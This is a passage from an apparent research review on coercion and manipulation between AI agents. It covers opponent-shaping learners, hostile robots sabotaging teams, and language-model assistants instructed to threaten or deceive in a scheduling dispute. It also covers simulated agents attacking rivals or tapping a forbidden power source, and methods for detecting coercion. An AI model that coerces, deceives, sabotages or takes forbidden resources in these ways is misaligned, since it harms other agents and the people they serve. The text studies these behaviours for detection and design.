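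The new shaper earned more than agents trained by the other shaping methods. Its naive partners cleaned significantly more often than it did and zapped it less. The river was cleaner, more apples grew, and the partners earned more than they did when paired with the other shapers. The difference in cleaning time between the two agents was also smaller than in those other pairings.

The naive learners' higher income does not rule out coercion, because a learner working under threat can still earn more than one in a constant fight. The researchers compared the learners' income with income in games that had more zapping and a dirtier river, not with what they would have earned if their partners had left them alone.

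The results also don't establish that the shaper made a threat. It might have used zaps as a threat, freezing its partner whenever the partner left the river. But it could also have increased cleaning by letting a cooperative partner eat more apples, or by picking apples so quickly that cleaning became the better use of the partner's time. Meulemans and colleagues report how often agents cleaned and zapped, but not whether the shaper's zaps followed a refusal to clean. Less zapping could even mean that a threat worked so well that the shaper seldom had to carry it out.

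CleanUp-lite does show that an agent can learn to change how it and a co-player divide the work, using only moves in a shared space. This is harder than choosing between two actions, since cleaning, walking and aiming all take several steps. When the researchers trained shapers in a mixed group, where three-quarters of their partners were naive, the shapers zapped one another even less and shared the cleaning more evenly. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ability to train a partner led to cooperation when both agents had it.

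### A target that adapts without retraining

Freezing an agent's parameters stops its co-player from training it, but Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that the agent can still be extorted if it can adapt during an episode. Their agents are sequence models, networks that predict what comes next from everything that has happened so far in the episode. Such a network can change its behaviour during an episode while its parameters stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning.

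Weis and colleagues first trained an agent to play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against many simple opponents. Each opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which opponent it faced, so it learned to infer this from the opponent's moves and settle on the best reply within the 100 rounds. The researchers then froze the agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, pushing it into cooperating on unequal terms.

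This looks like extortion rather than simple exploitation. The frozen agent had learned to look for the best reply, so its cooperation suggests the new agent made cooperating worthwhile. The evidence is indirect, because an agent trained on simple opponents could misjudge a more complicated one.

When Weis and colleagues trained two of these extorters against each other, both became more cooperative, first within episodes and then in their parameters. Ordinary learning agents also learned to cooperate, without special shaping methods, when they trained half the time against each other and half the time against the simple opponents. Agents that trained only with each other ended up defecting. Agents also defected when the researchers told them whom they were facing, because they no longer had to adapt to find out. The agents cooperated because they adapted to their opponents, which also made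 them vulnerable to extortion.

An ordinary learner can find extortion without a special "opponent-shaping" algorithm if its co-player adapts fast enough for the effect to show up in the same episode. This weakens the argument that naive learners can't use threats because they ignore later episodes. So far, the evidence comes only from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent needs to learn just two moves and a way of responding to them.

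### When the target would do better to refuse

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shaping between language models. Each player was a copy of *gemma-2-2b-it*, a small model with about two billion parameters, and chose its move by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". The naive model saw the rules and the latest moves, and updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper, trained with a method called ShapeLLM, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes. The models could not talk to or pay each other.

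The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In the baseline, both models were naive learners.

| Game | Baseline payoffs | Shaper | Target | If the target refused to go along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | At least 1, by defecting |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 on average, by choosing at random |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | Less than 1, because both would crash |

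The Prisoner's Dilemma result is more extreme than extortion. An extorter has to leave its target better off than mutual defection would, or the target has no reason to cooperate. This target got 0.10 and could have got 1 by defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the target cooperating, and then slowly withdrew nearly all of it. The middle stage might have been extortion, but the final one wasn't. By then the target was cooperating without a reason to, as the lever-puller did in LIO's Escape Room.

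In Matching Pennies, one player wins when the two choices match and the other wins when they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the shaper has nothing to demand. It did well because its co-player had become predictable.

Chicken fits the definition of coercion best. Each player can swerve or go straight, and if both go straight they crash, which is terrible for both. The shaper almost entirely stopped swerving early in training, and the target learned to swerve. The target would have crashed if it had refused, so the rules of the game made the punishment conditional on its choice. The shaper didn't need to react to each choice. It only had to go straight consistently enough for the target to learn that it wouldn't swerve.

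In the baseline for Chicken, two naive models always settled into a pattern where one went straight and the other swerved. The average of 2.00 combines runs that favoured one model with runs that favoured the other, so some targets would have swerved even without a shaper. The shaper still harmed the target by ensuring the outcome that favoured itself, which removed the target's chance of coming out ahead.

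Shapers could also exploit naive models that were not already inclined to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99 against models that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. They had to encourage the less cooperative models for longer before exploiting them. Giving a naive learner a summary of the current episode's moves did not produce the same effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success.

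The same method also helped in games where both models could gain. In Stag Hunt, 90 per cent of naive pairs settled on hunting hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both models hunted stag and averaged 3.96. An agent that can train its partner may learn to use that ability to coerce, exploit or cooperate, depending on the payoffs and the partner.

### Two ways to manipulate a team

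None of these shaping experiments included a peer-incentive channel, so none can show what agents do when they lose one. The closest work studies manipulation of both incentives and moves in the same system. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) put a hostile robot into a team that used LIO. An extended version of *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added an attack that combines both kinds of manipulation. The main test is a simulated version of Escape Room.

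| What the hostile robot does | What it manipulates | Effect on the team |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores incoming incentives but keeps sending its own | Incentives | It earns more than the others, and the team learns the task sooner |
| Sends everyone a constant payment of 50 | Incentives | Final success falls to almost zero |
| Stands still | Moves | The team fails unless it has a robot to spare |
| Minimises its own reward | Moves | The team fails unless it has a robot to spare |

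The robot that ignored incentives cut the time to learn the two-robot task from 20,000 episodes to 12,500. With four robots, two of them needed at the lever, the time fell from 14,000 episodes to 10,500. Li and colleagues suggest that a robot which doesn't respond to payments gives the others something stable to learn from, whereas in ordinary LIO each robot keeps adjusting to the others' changing incentives.

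The payments of 50 show that banning penalties is not enough to make the channel safe. The ban would allow them because they are gifts, but each is larger than any reward in the game, and the recipient gets it whatever it does. This makes it hard for recipients to tell useful actions from useless ones, so they stop learning to cooperate. A cap on payments would help here.

An idle robot can make a group's task fail through its moves alone. The success rate fell to zero when one of two robots was idle and the lever needed one of them, and also when one of four was idle and three had to pull. When only two of the four had to pull, the other three could do the job without the idle robot. Nikkhoo and colleagues report that the cooperating robots sent negative incentives to get the idle robot to move, without success. Penalties could not change its behaviour because it did nothing regardless of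 its reward.

The combined attack adjusts both the hostile robot's incentives and its policy. Its two objectives are to earn more than the other robots while limiting what it spends on incentives, and to raise or lower the team's total reward. At each step, the algorithm weights these objectives so that progress on one doesn't undo progress on the other. Li and colleagues tested the attack on LIO and on Reciprocators, a newer framework in which agents influence one another by returning good or bad treatment.

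The attack sharply reduced Reciprocators' success. In Escape Room, their success rate fell from more than 80 per cent to below 30 per cent in the four-robot version with one robot to spare, and to nearly zero in the version with none to spare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it fell from almost 90 per cent to below 10. It also fell close to zero in Stag Hunt, where everyone has to hunt together to earn 5, though the other hunters could still partly defend themselves by catching hares for 1 each. Against LIO in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the combined attack made little difference.

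The incentive channel stayed open in all these attacks, including those that worked only through moves, so these numbers don't measure the effect of banning penalties. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the combined attacker with one that had lost the ability to send penalties. Attacks through moves and attacks through incentives can each do harm even if an attacker never replaces one with the other.

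The attacks also lack a demand. The idle robot stays idle whatever its teammates do, so the contingency is zero. This is sabotage, and it would become coercion only if the robot went back to work when the others complied. PIMbot is therefore evidence about the harm a robot can still do through its ordinary moves, especially when the team cannot replace it, but not about whether a learner would turn that harm into a threat.

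### The missing comparison

No known experiment trains the same agents with penalties allowed and with penalties forbidden, then compares how often they use other moves to harm a co-player that refuses a demand, though one may exist. The closest experiments each lack an essential part of this comparison. The LIO experiments disabled the beam in Cleanup, Lupu and Precup allowed gifts and a laser but never penalties, and the shaping agents had no penalty channel to remove.

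Existing results show that learning agents could coerce one another through ordinary moves instead of penalties, but not that a ban on penalties causes them to switch. Press and Dyson proved that ordinary moves can enforce an unequal bargain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Meulemans and colleagues showed that learners can find nearly the same strategies. In CleanUp-lite, a small grid world, shapers got more work out of their partners, though perhaps not through threats. A shaper gains from influencing its co-player by any available means, so if a designer removed the easiest one, the shaper would have an incentive to learn another.

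But a coercer might already have been zapping its partner to freeze it, as well as fining it. Banning fines would then weaken its threat without making it zap more. Alternatively, the remaining moves might be too weak to enforce any demand, or lose the coercer too much reward, and it would give up. An agent like LIO, whose policy learns only within an episode, might never look for a replacement for fines.

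Even an increase in zapping after a ban on fines would be hard to interpret. Agents may shoot only to protect their apples, as Perolat and colleagues' armed agent did. The total number of shots would rise whether agents had started making threats or were just fighting more over food.

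## Can language-model agents turn ordinary tools into threats?

Agents built on large language models rarely have a peer-incentive channel, because a working agent usually has no running reward that a co-player could raise or lower. Experiments like ShapeLLM, where models keep learning from their payoffs in a small matrix game, are an exception. Working agents do share calendars, files, budgets and online services, so one agent can harm the others through an environment action, such as overwriting a shared file or spending a joint budget. A ban on penalties would change nothing for these agents, because any coercion between them already works through ordinary actions.

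*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rate-limited online service that many assistants use on behalf of different people. The assistants affect one another only through the service, which slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. Crawlers competing to collect training data have already accidentally overloaded small code-hosting websites and taken some of them down. Overloading a service to coerce others has the same weakness as eating orange mushrooms, because it hurts every user, including those that complied.

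Harm to a language-model agent is harder to measure than harm in a grid world, where an observer can count lost apples. Smith and colleagues point to what an AI agent's work depends on, such as finishing its task, keeping its tools and scoring well on performance metrics, and leave aside whether the agent can experience harm. How hard a target tries to protect its task, tools and scores depends on its training and instructions, so two targets in the same position may respond very differently to the same threat.

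### A dispute over a meeting

Smith and colleagues tested coercion between equals by having two assistants arrange a one-hour meeting between two team leaders, neither of whom has authority over the other. Each assistant represents one leader and sees only that leader's calendar. Of the eight possible slots, the leader prefers one, finds one to four acceptable, and finds the rest undesirable because they clash with other appointments. The researchers wrote 50 pairs of calendars. In every pair, one leader's preferred slot clashes with the other's appointments, and the two leaders share only one acceptable slot.

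The assistants take turns sending messages, and each can place a hold on a slot. They book the meeting when their holds match. If the holds still differ when the messages run out, there is no meeting. Neither assistant knows how many messages it has.

In the coercion runs, the first assistant had two extra tools. One files a review of how well the other team leader collaborates. The review goes on that leader's professional record, where managers can see it, and the assistant can't withdraw it. The other tool reports the other assistant for misconduct, which may lead the organisation to restrict, suspend or remove that assistant. An organisation could have good reasons to provide both tools. The target receives a notice whenever the first assistant uses either tool.

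The researchers told the first assistant to use these tools to apply coercive pressure, without making anything up. It also had to stick to its preferred slot, without proposing alternatives or arguing for the slot on its merits. Six models played the first assistant and three played the target, giving 18 pairings. The researchers planned about 100 runs for each pairing under each instruction. The first assistant scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an undesirable one or no meeting.

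| Instruction to the first assistant | Runs | Got its preferred slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 1,981 | 2.7% | 0% | 0.511 |
| Persuade | 2,064 | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.506 |
| Deceive | 2,141 | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coerce | 2,359 | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

Fair negotiators nearly always found the slot that suited both leaders. When the first assistant used coercion, it got its preferred slot in more than half of the runs, but most of the remaining runs ended without a meeting, so its average score barely rose. The outcome depended heavily on the target model. Gemma 4 31B gave up the slot in 79 per cent of coercion runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 73 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 13 per cent, and 83 per cent of its runs ended without a meeting.

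Smith and colleagues mistakenly stopped the coercion runs after 8 messages instead of 12. Every coercion run without a meeting ended at that limit, so some targets might have given in later. They therefore treat the measured gain as a minimum. They also warn against comparing coercion directly with persuasion or deception, because only the coercing assistant was told never to compromise.

Those orders may explain more of the gain than the threats do. The instruction to coerce raised the share of runs with a stated threat by only about 43 percentage points. Coercion runs without a stated threat beat the fair negotiators by at least as much as those with one. Runs in which the assistant threatened but made no false claims scored about 0.12 below the fair negotiators. Selection may explain part of this, since an assistant doesn't need to threaten a target that gives way at once.

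Refusing every slot but one is an ordinary move, like going straight in Chicken. Suppose the target's results count on the same scale as the first assistant's. A compromise gives the target 0.5, while giving in and having no meeting both give it 0. If a deadlock also brought even a mildly damaging review, giving in would be the better choice. The first assistant also loses 0.5 in a deadlock compared with a compromise, so it might back down if it were free to compromise. But its instructions commit it in advance, which is the advantage that Schelling's threateners look for.

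A review that the assistant can't withdraw is a poor fit for a promise to stop, because the target can't undo the harm by giving in and can only hope to avoid the next one. Runs where the assistant used its punitive tools on two or more turns scored about 0.40 below the fair negotiators. This doesn't prove that repeated punishment backfires, because the assistant has more occasion to punish again when the target has already refused.

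### Coercing on instruction

The researchers told these agents to coerce. They say their results measure whether an agent can use leverage it already has, not whether it can obtain leverage, and they gave the agents more authority than most real deployments would. The fair negotiators didn't have the two extra tools, so no condition shows what an assistant would do with those tools if told only to get a good slot. The researchers also never removed one means of pressure to see whether agents turned to another, so the study provides no evidence of channel substitution.

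The models' willingness to coerce also did not always match their ability. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to coerce, the models stated a threat in only 21 of 4,461 runs across all settings, and all 21 were in the scheduling task.

A business simulation provides some evidence of a model looking for leverage. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a 2026 report from Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it as a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. If the competitor refused, the obvious punishment would be to stop supplying it. A competitor with other suppliers could ignore that threat, but it would have much more to lose after giving them up. The plan to gain this power falls short of a threat, but it involved only ordinary trade, which is harmless in itself.

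### Scarcity without demands

Simulations in which language-model agents compete for resources show plenty of harm, but little sign that it depends on another agent refusing a demand. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model share an energy reserve that refills itself, fastest when it is moderately full. Each agent is told to keep its own electricity running, and can store energy privately, contribute to the reserve, cut its own use or draw energy out.

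The agents preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed energy. When their needs exceeded the fastest possible refill rate by 20 per cent, they asked for about 1.21 times that refill rate over the first 12 rounds. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest. This overuse hurt each agent as well as the others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's.

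These agents could not have coerced one another. They couldn't communicate, trade, or see what the others had contributed or withdrawn, so an agent that drained the reserve to punish a co-player could not have made the punishment depend on what that co-player did.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tests agents that can gather energy, share it, reproduce and attack one another directly. The agents shared energy when it was plentiful. Under extreme scarcity, attack rates among the larger models passed 80 per cent, although nobody had instructed the agents to survive. Agents in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues similarly learned to tag their rivals once apples ran short. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether any attack followed a refused demand.

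One agent's written reasoning in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) shows the motive more clearly. The agent's prompt stressed its own survival and reproduction. At the second step, it attacked another agent with the same prompt, without provocation, and took 6 of its 20 hit points. It had reasoned that an agent of its own type would be its most dangerous competitor and had to be eliminated first. The victim had no way to comply, because the attacker wanted it gone. The attacker struck again in each social round from step 4 to step 9, and a coalition of other agents killed it at step 15.

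In a transcript from *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), four agents emptied a shared battery, then all moved to a forbidden power source in the same turn and kept tapping it for the rest of the simulation. Each agent reasoned about its own power level, and none tried to make another agent do anything. Most of these simulations give agents a reason to take resources but little reason to want a co-player's work, so they are a weak test of coercion. A language-model version of Cleanup, in which one agent's food depends on another's labour, would be a better test.

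### Threats in words

A coercer in Cleanup has to fire many times before a naive learner connects the shots with leaving the river. A language-model agent can state the demand, the harm and the promise to stop in one sentence, so it can threaten a stranger in a single meeting without training the target first.

The target can also recognise a threat as coercion. When the target was reviewing the other agent's work, instructing that agent to coerce raised approvals modestly overall, but targets that still refused after a threat usually called it coercion and disregarded it. A naive learner can't do this, because a loss changes its policy regardless of the cause.

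Designers can also tell a target how to respond to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests prompts that give an agent a surrogate goal, one it would not otherwise care about, in the hope that threateners will target that goal instead of its real ones. One prompt has the agent take a person's threat to burn their own money as seriously as a threat to its real goals, and otherwise behave as before. If the threat fails and the threatener carries it out, they burn their money without harming the agent's real goals. This works only if the agent can recognise which messages contain such a threat.

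Telling a threat from an offer can be difficult even when everything is in writing. An assistant with the review tool could offer the other team leader a good review for agreeing, or threaten a bad one for refusing. If good reviews are customary, a warning that there won't be one falls between the two. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond (2026), *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, which examines how agents reason about threats and offers but not how well they can use them.

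### Banning the message or removing the tool

A designer worried about coercion between language-model agents might forbid threatening messages, but would first have to define a threat. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) gives a definition for labelling negotiations between agents. A message is threatening if it implies bad consequences for not complying, uses coercive or punitive language, and aims to change what the partner does. In the paper's example, an agent says it will take all the stone and get them both annulled unless its partner leaves the stone to it. A neutral warning that overdrawing leads to annulment doesn't count, although it may convey the same fact.

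People disagree about whether an agent has expressed a threat. Smith and colleagues asked paid raters to judge this for a sample of their transcripts. The raters agreed with the automatic scorer 82 per cent of the time, and two raters who read the same transcript agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time. The scorer also misses agents that coerce only through their tools, because it looks for stated threats. A message filter built the same way would miss them too.

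Even if a filter blocked every threatening message, the agent in the example could still take the stone, and the scheduling assistant could still file a bad review after each refusal and then repeat its request. The target would see the notice and might work out the connection, but it would have only a few events to go on, and nobody could promise it that the reviews would stop. A message ban therefore makes coercion less reliable, especially in a short encounter. It may also lead to more actual harm, because a coercer that can't state its threat has to demonstrate it.

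Removing the tool directly lowers harm capacity. An assistant that can't file misconduct reports can still threaten to, but the bluff fails against a target that knows which tools the assistant has. Removing the tool also blocks honest reports of real misconduct, which a message ban does not. An assistant with neither tool can still insist on its preferred slot until the messages run out, so that the other team leader loses the meeting.

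## How can an observer tell coercion from competition?

A penalty transfer is easy to audit. The peer-incentive channel processes each penalty's sender, recipient and size, so a designer can log them and look for a sender that penalises a co-player whenever that co-player stops working. An environment action leaves no such record. A log of moves may show one agent standing in a corridor for 40 steps while another walks up to it and turns back. The second agent lost whatever it would have earned on the far side, but the log doesn't show how much because the agent never got there. An emptied orchard is even harder to interpret, because several agents ate from it and each gained apples by doing so.

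### Counting hits

One cheap measure of hostility is how much time agents spend out of play. The peace metric of Perolat and colleagues is the average number of agents in play at each step,

$$P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{T},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, and $K$ the number of steps that agents spend in time-out, added up over all of them. With twelve agents and 1,000 steps, an episode without tags scores 12. If the agents land 120 tags and each removes its target for 25 steps, they lose 3,000 steps between them and the score falls to 9.

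The score stays at 12 whether an agent blocks a corridor with its body all episode or strips a co-player's patch of apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the score could not fall below its maximum, even though the agents used up their apples sooner than agents with the beam did.

The metric alone also can't separate coercion from competition, because it gives the same score to 120 tags in a scramble for apples and 120 tags on a worker that keeps leaving the river. A rising score is ambiguous too. It can rise because a threat has succeeded, since a worker that has given in stays at the river and is no longer tagged, which brings the score back up towards 12. It can also rise for harmless reasons, as it did early in training in the commons game, when the agents had found no use for the beam.

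### Replaying the game without the suspect move

A better measure compares what happened to the target with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applied to a target's return $G$, their definition becomes

$$h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; G_{\text{default}} - G_{\text{actual}}\right)\right].$$

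Here $G_{\text{default}}$ is the return the target would have received if the other agent had taken some default action in the same circumstances, including the same luck. The expectation averages over whatever the observer doesn't know about those circumstances.

The maximum keeps a benefit in one case from cancelling a harm in another. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, while the second cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. Both have an 80 per cent recovery rate, but the first harms nobody, whereas 10 per cent of patients given the second die from it when they would have survived untreated. Chelărescu's exploitation metric also counts only losses, but it compares two whole training regimes and can't show which move caused a loss.

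In a grid world, the observer saves the full state of the game just before a suspect shot and lets the episode continue. It then restores the saved state, replaces the shot with a neutral action, and runs the episode again with the same random numbers. Fixing these numbers separately for each square and step helps, because otherwise one changed move can shift every later draw and make apples grow in different places for reasons unrelated to the shot. The worker from the earlier example, frozen once for 25 steps, earned 7.5 in the original episode and earns 10 in the replay, so the harm from the shot is 2.5.

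The rival's policy is still running in the replay, though, so the rival may fire one step later. The worker then still loses 25 steps, and the measured harm is zero. The observer can prevent this by disabling the rival's beam for the rest of the episode. The same problem arises if a second rival would have shot the worker had the first held its fire. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost the clubs regardless, yet Alice seems to have harmed him. Richens and colleagues solve this by changing Alice's action while holding Eve's fixed at what it actually was, which leaves Bob with his clubs.

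Richens and colleagues don't apply this solution everywhere. In one case, Alice steals one dollar from Bob before a more skilful thief can take two. In another, she shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, but in their view the theft harmed Bob and the shot did him no harm overall. So the observer can't use a formula to decide whether to let other agents react in the replay. The choice depends on whether the observer cares about the move itself or about everything that followed from it.

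*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to measure how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. The method starts with what actually happened and a replay in which one action is different. It then constructs a third sequence that keeps the original action but has some chosen agents behave as they would have in the replay, while everyone else acts as they actually did. Any difference between this sequence's outcome and the real one came through the chosen agents. In Cleanup, this could show how much of a frozen worker's loss was due to a third agent that took its apples. In the paper's tests, which included a simulation of a clinician who can override an AI's treatment for sepsis, other agents' behaviour often accounted for much of an action's effect.

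The measured harm also depends on the choice of neutral action. If the rival stands still in the replay, it eats nothing, so the worker gets apples that any ordinary co-player would have taken. If the rival instead forages as usual and takes one apple the worker would have eaten, the worker earns 9 in the replay and the harm falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

Whether an omission counts as harm depends on the default it is compared with. Alice doesn't ordinarily harm Bob by never giving him golf clubs, but she does if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for them. Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question, so whoever asks whether harm occurred must specify it. If an agent stops cleaning the river, it does no harm when the default is to rest, but when the default is to clean, it is responsible for every apple that fails to grow as a result. Using being left alone as the baseline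 sets the default to what the cleaner would do if it had nothing to gain by pressuring its co-player. An observer could estimate that by training the cleaner beside a partner whose policy never changes.

An observer needs longer replays to detect delayed effects. An agent that strips an apple patch may do its co-player no harm for 100 steps, then deprive it of twenty apples over the rest of the episode. Effects on learning last longer than any episode. If a rival's shots have trained a worker to stay at the river, the worker loses most in later episodes, when the rival hardly fires. A replay with fixed policies will not show this loss. The observer would have to repeat the training with and without the shots, which takes far more computing.

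All of this requires a simulator that the observer can restart, and nobody can restart a live online service with other people's agents in it. The observer of a live service has only records, and several models of the world may fit those records yet predict different results for an action that wasn't taken. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that records alone are not enough to determine agent-specific effects in general, but are enough under an added assumption about how chance enters the process. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), a study of software that advises human experts, finds that observational data can at least bound average harm under certain assumptions.

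### Forcing compliance and refusal

A rival that causes a worker a large loss may only be collecting apples. To identify coercion, the observer also needs to know whether the rival's actions depend on whether the worker complies. This is hard to tell from ordinary play, because a worker that refuses usually differs from one that complies in where it stands and what it has just done. *Punishment*, a review of research on animals and humans, warns of a related problem in studies of people, where players who give more after others punish them may only be matching what the rest of the group gives. Some well-known studies did not control for this.

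Taking control of the worker is safer. Starting from the same saved state, the observer scripts the worker to keep cleaning in some runs and to leave for the apple field in others. The rival follows its own policy throughout, and the observer counts the runs in which the rival zaps the worker within, say, 50 steps. A third script, in which the worker refuses to clean by standing idle on the riverbank, is worth adding. The table gives invented results for three rivals, with 100 runs under each script.

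| | Zaps after leaving for the field | Zaps after idling at the river | Zaps after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rival B | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Rival C | 60 | 10 | 10 |

Rival A zaps equally often whatever the worker does. Its contingency is zero, so it is competing with the worker, however much harm it does. Rival B has a contingency of 0.7 when the worker leaves and 0.6 when it idles, as a coercer demanding work would. (With 100 runs per script, a measured contingency of zero has a margin of error of about 0.13 at these rates, so Rival A could still be slightly contingent. A thousand runs would reduce the margin to about 0.04.)

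Rival C is no more likely to fire when the worker refuses to clean but stays away from the apples than when the worker cleans. It would look like a coercer if the observer compared only leaving the river with cleaning, which gives a contingency of 0.5. That comparison is misleading because a worker that leaves the river walks in among the apples, where a competitor has a reason to shoot it. Rival C might still be enforcing a demand to stay out of the field. The observer can check by removing the apples and sending the worker in, because a rival that only protects its food gains nothing by firing once the apples are gone.

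An observer can also test why the rival fires. Attributing intentions to software is contentious, but *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a definition of intention that can be tested through behaviour, for both reinforcement learners and language agents. A similar test would be to retrain the rival from scratch beside a worker that never changes its behaviour in response to shots. If the rival still learns to fire, the immediate gain is enough to explain why. If it doesn't, its original firing probably depended on changing the worker's behaviour.

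Partial observation makes a coercer's behaviour look less contingent on refusal than it is. Suppose a rival fires with probability 0.8 when it sees the worker refuse and 0.1 otherwise, but sees only half of the refusals. It then fires after 45 per cent of refusals, so the measured contingency is 0.35 instead of 0.7. The observer should use the lower figure to work out whether the threat makes compliance worthwhile for the worker, but should look separately at the runs where the worker was in the rival's view to find out how the rival responds to refusals it sees.

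The test handles withheld work better than a replay does, because the observer can count how often a cleaner stops after each response without having to choose a neutral action first. But the observer can't use it to distinguish a threat from an offer, because an agent that helps only those who comply has a contingency of 1 whether its help is a bonus or something the co-player would otherwise have received. People do punish by withholding help, as well as by confrontation, and Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016) studied both responses to strangers who break norms in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field*. Neither kind of punishment increased with the seriousness of the violation, although concern about retaliation did. An observer who expects a bigger refusal to bring a bigger punishment could therefore overlook some punishment,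 at least among people.

Language-model agents can explain their decisions, but the explanations may not help an observer much. Smith and colleagues ran oversight tests in which one agent reviewed another's proposal, and reviewers gave 943 approvals after a threat. Nearly all came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. The approval messages contained 71 sentences that mentioned the threats or their consequences, and none gave them as a reason to approve. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have been enough on their own, or that they may have let the reviewer give in without appearing to. Their data are consistent with both readings.

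The actions could also be ambiguous. The Claude models, which rarely made threats even when told to, used a punitive tool in about a quarter of their runs in these tests. They nearly always used it to log a code review as blocking a software release, which a conscientious colleague might also do. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with ordinary runs is uneven too, because those runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, while the coercing agent could keep trying after a rejection. A contingency test should similarly give complying and refusing workers the same number of steps within the rival's range.

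### Threats that nobody carries out

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an observer may be able to spot extortion without interfering. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) presents a method for doing so and tests it on the largest known collection of strategies for the game. Four probabilities fully describe any of Press and Dyson's extorters, and an observer can estimate them from a long game if all four outcomes keep occurring. But if the threat works so well that the target always cooperates, the observer never sees how the extorter responds to a defection.

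*The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) describes the same problem in animal research and recommends deliberately breaking the rules to see what happens. Coral-dwelling gobies live in groups ordered by size, with a fairly constant size gap between neighbouring ranks, and observers rarely see one fish evict another. In the laboratory, Wong and colleagues paired fish of various sizes. The larger fish tolerated a much smaller one, but drove the smaller fish out when the gap was narrower than any found in natural groups. In a further experiment, smaller fish stopped feeding as they neared the size at which eviction was likely, so the threat had been shaping their growth even though it was rarely carried out.

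In banded mongooses, by contrast, dominant females often evict subordinates, yet the subordinates don't hold back from breeding to avoid it. Eviction is often temporary, and non-breeders are sometimes evicted too, so eviction depends less on whether a female breeds. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* compares the two species and notes that visible aggression is common where the threat fails. A count of attacks, like the peace metric, would rank the mongooses as the more coercive species.

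Forced refusal can also miss a real threat. In a cooperative cichlid, helpers may have to work to be allowed to stay in the group. When researchers kept some helpers from defending the group against a predator, the helpers were not evicted, contrary to the theory, though they worked harder afterwards. Cant suggests that the lapse may have been too short. A learning rival could also ignore a single refusal and punish the fifth, so the script should sometimes refuse for one or more whole episodes. If the rival is a neural network and the worker gave in long ago, the rival hasn't met a refusal for thousands of episodes, and later updates may have changed how it responds to one. Testing copies of the rival saved earlier in training would show whether the threat existed when the worker learned to comply.

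Measuring the counterfactual harm of single moves doesn't work here, because there are no shots to replay. The harm is what the worker gives up by complying. The observer can measure this by training the worker beside a harmless partner, then subtracting its return under the suspected threat from its return with the harmless partner. The difference counts as coercion only if the suspected coercer also punishes the worker when it is forced to refuse. Otherwise the worker may have settled at the river for some other reason, as LIO's lever-puller kept pulling out of habit.

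### When punishers hide what they do

People behave differently when they are watched, but the tests so far assume that agents do not. In *To qualify as a social partner, humans hide severe punishment* (Rockenbach and Milinski, 2011), groups played a public goods game while an observer watched and later chose whom to play with. A Max Planck Society press release, *Punishment of egoistic behavior is not rewarded* (2011), describes the set-up. In the simplest version, four players decided in each round whether to contribute. Other versions let players punish one another at a cost to themselves or give to players with a good reputation. After 15 rounds, the observer could take a player's place in the group, paying extra to choose which one. Players could pay to hide a decision from the observer, and the observer could pay to hide whom it was watching.

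Players hid their low contributions and displayed their high ones. They also paid to hide their severe punishment of others, although observers chose partners by how much they contributed and seemed to ignore punishment. Rockenbach and Milinski call this a further puzzle. Much of this punishment was aimed at selfish players, so it may have been defensible.

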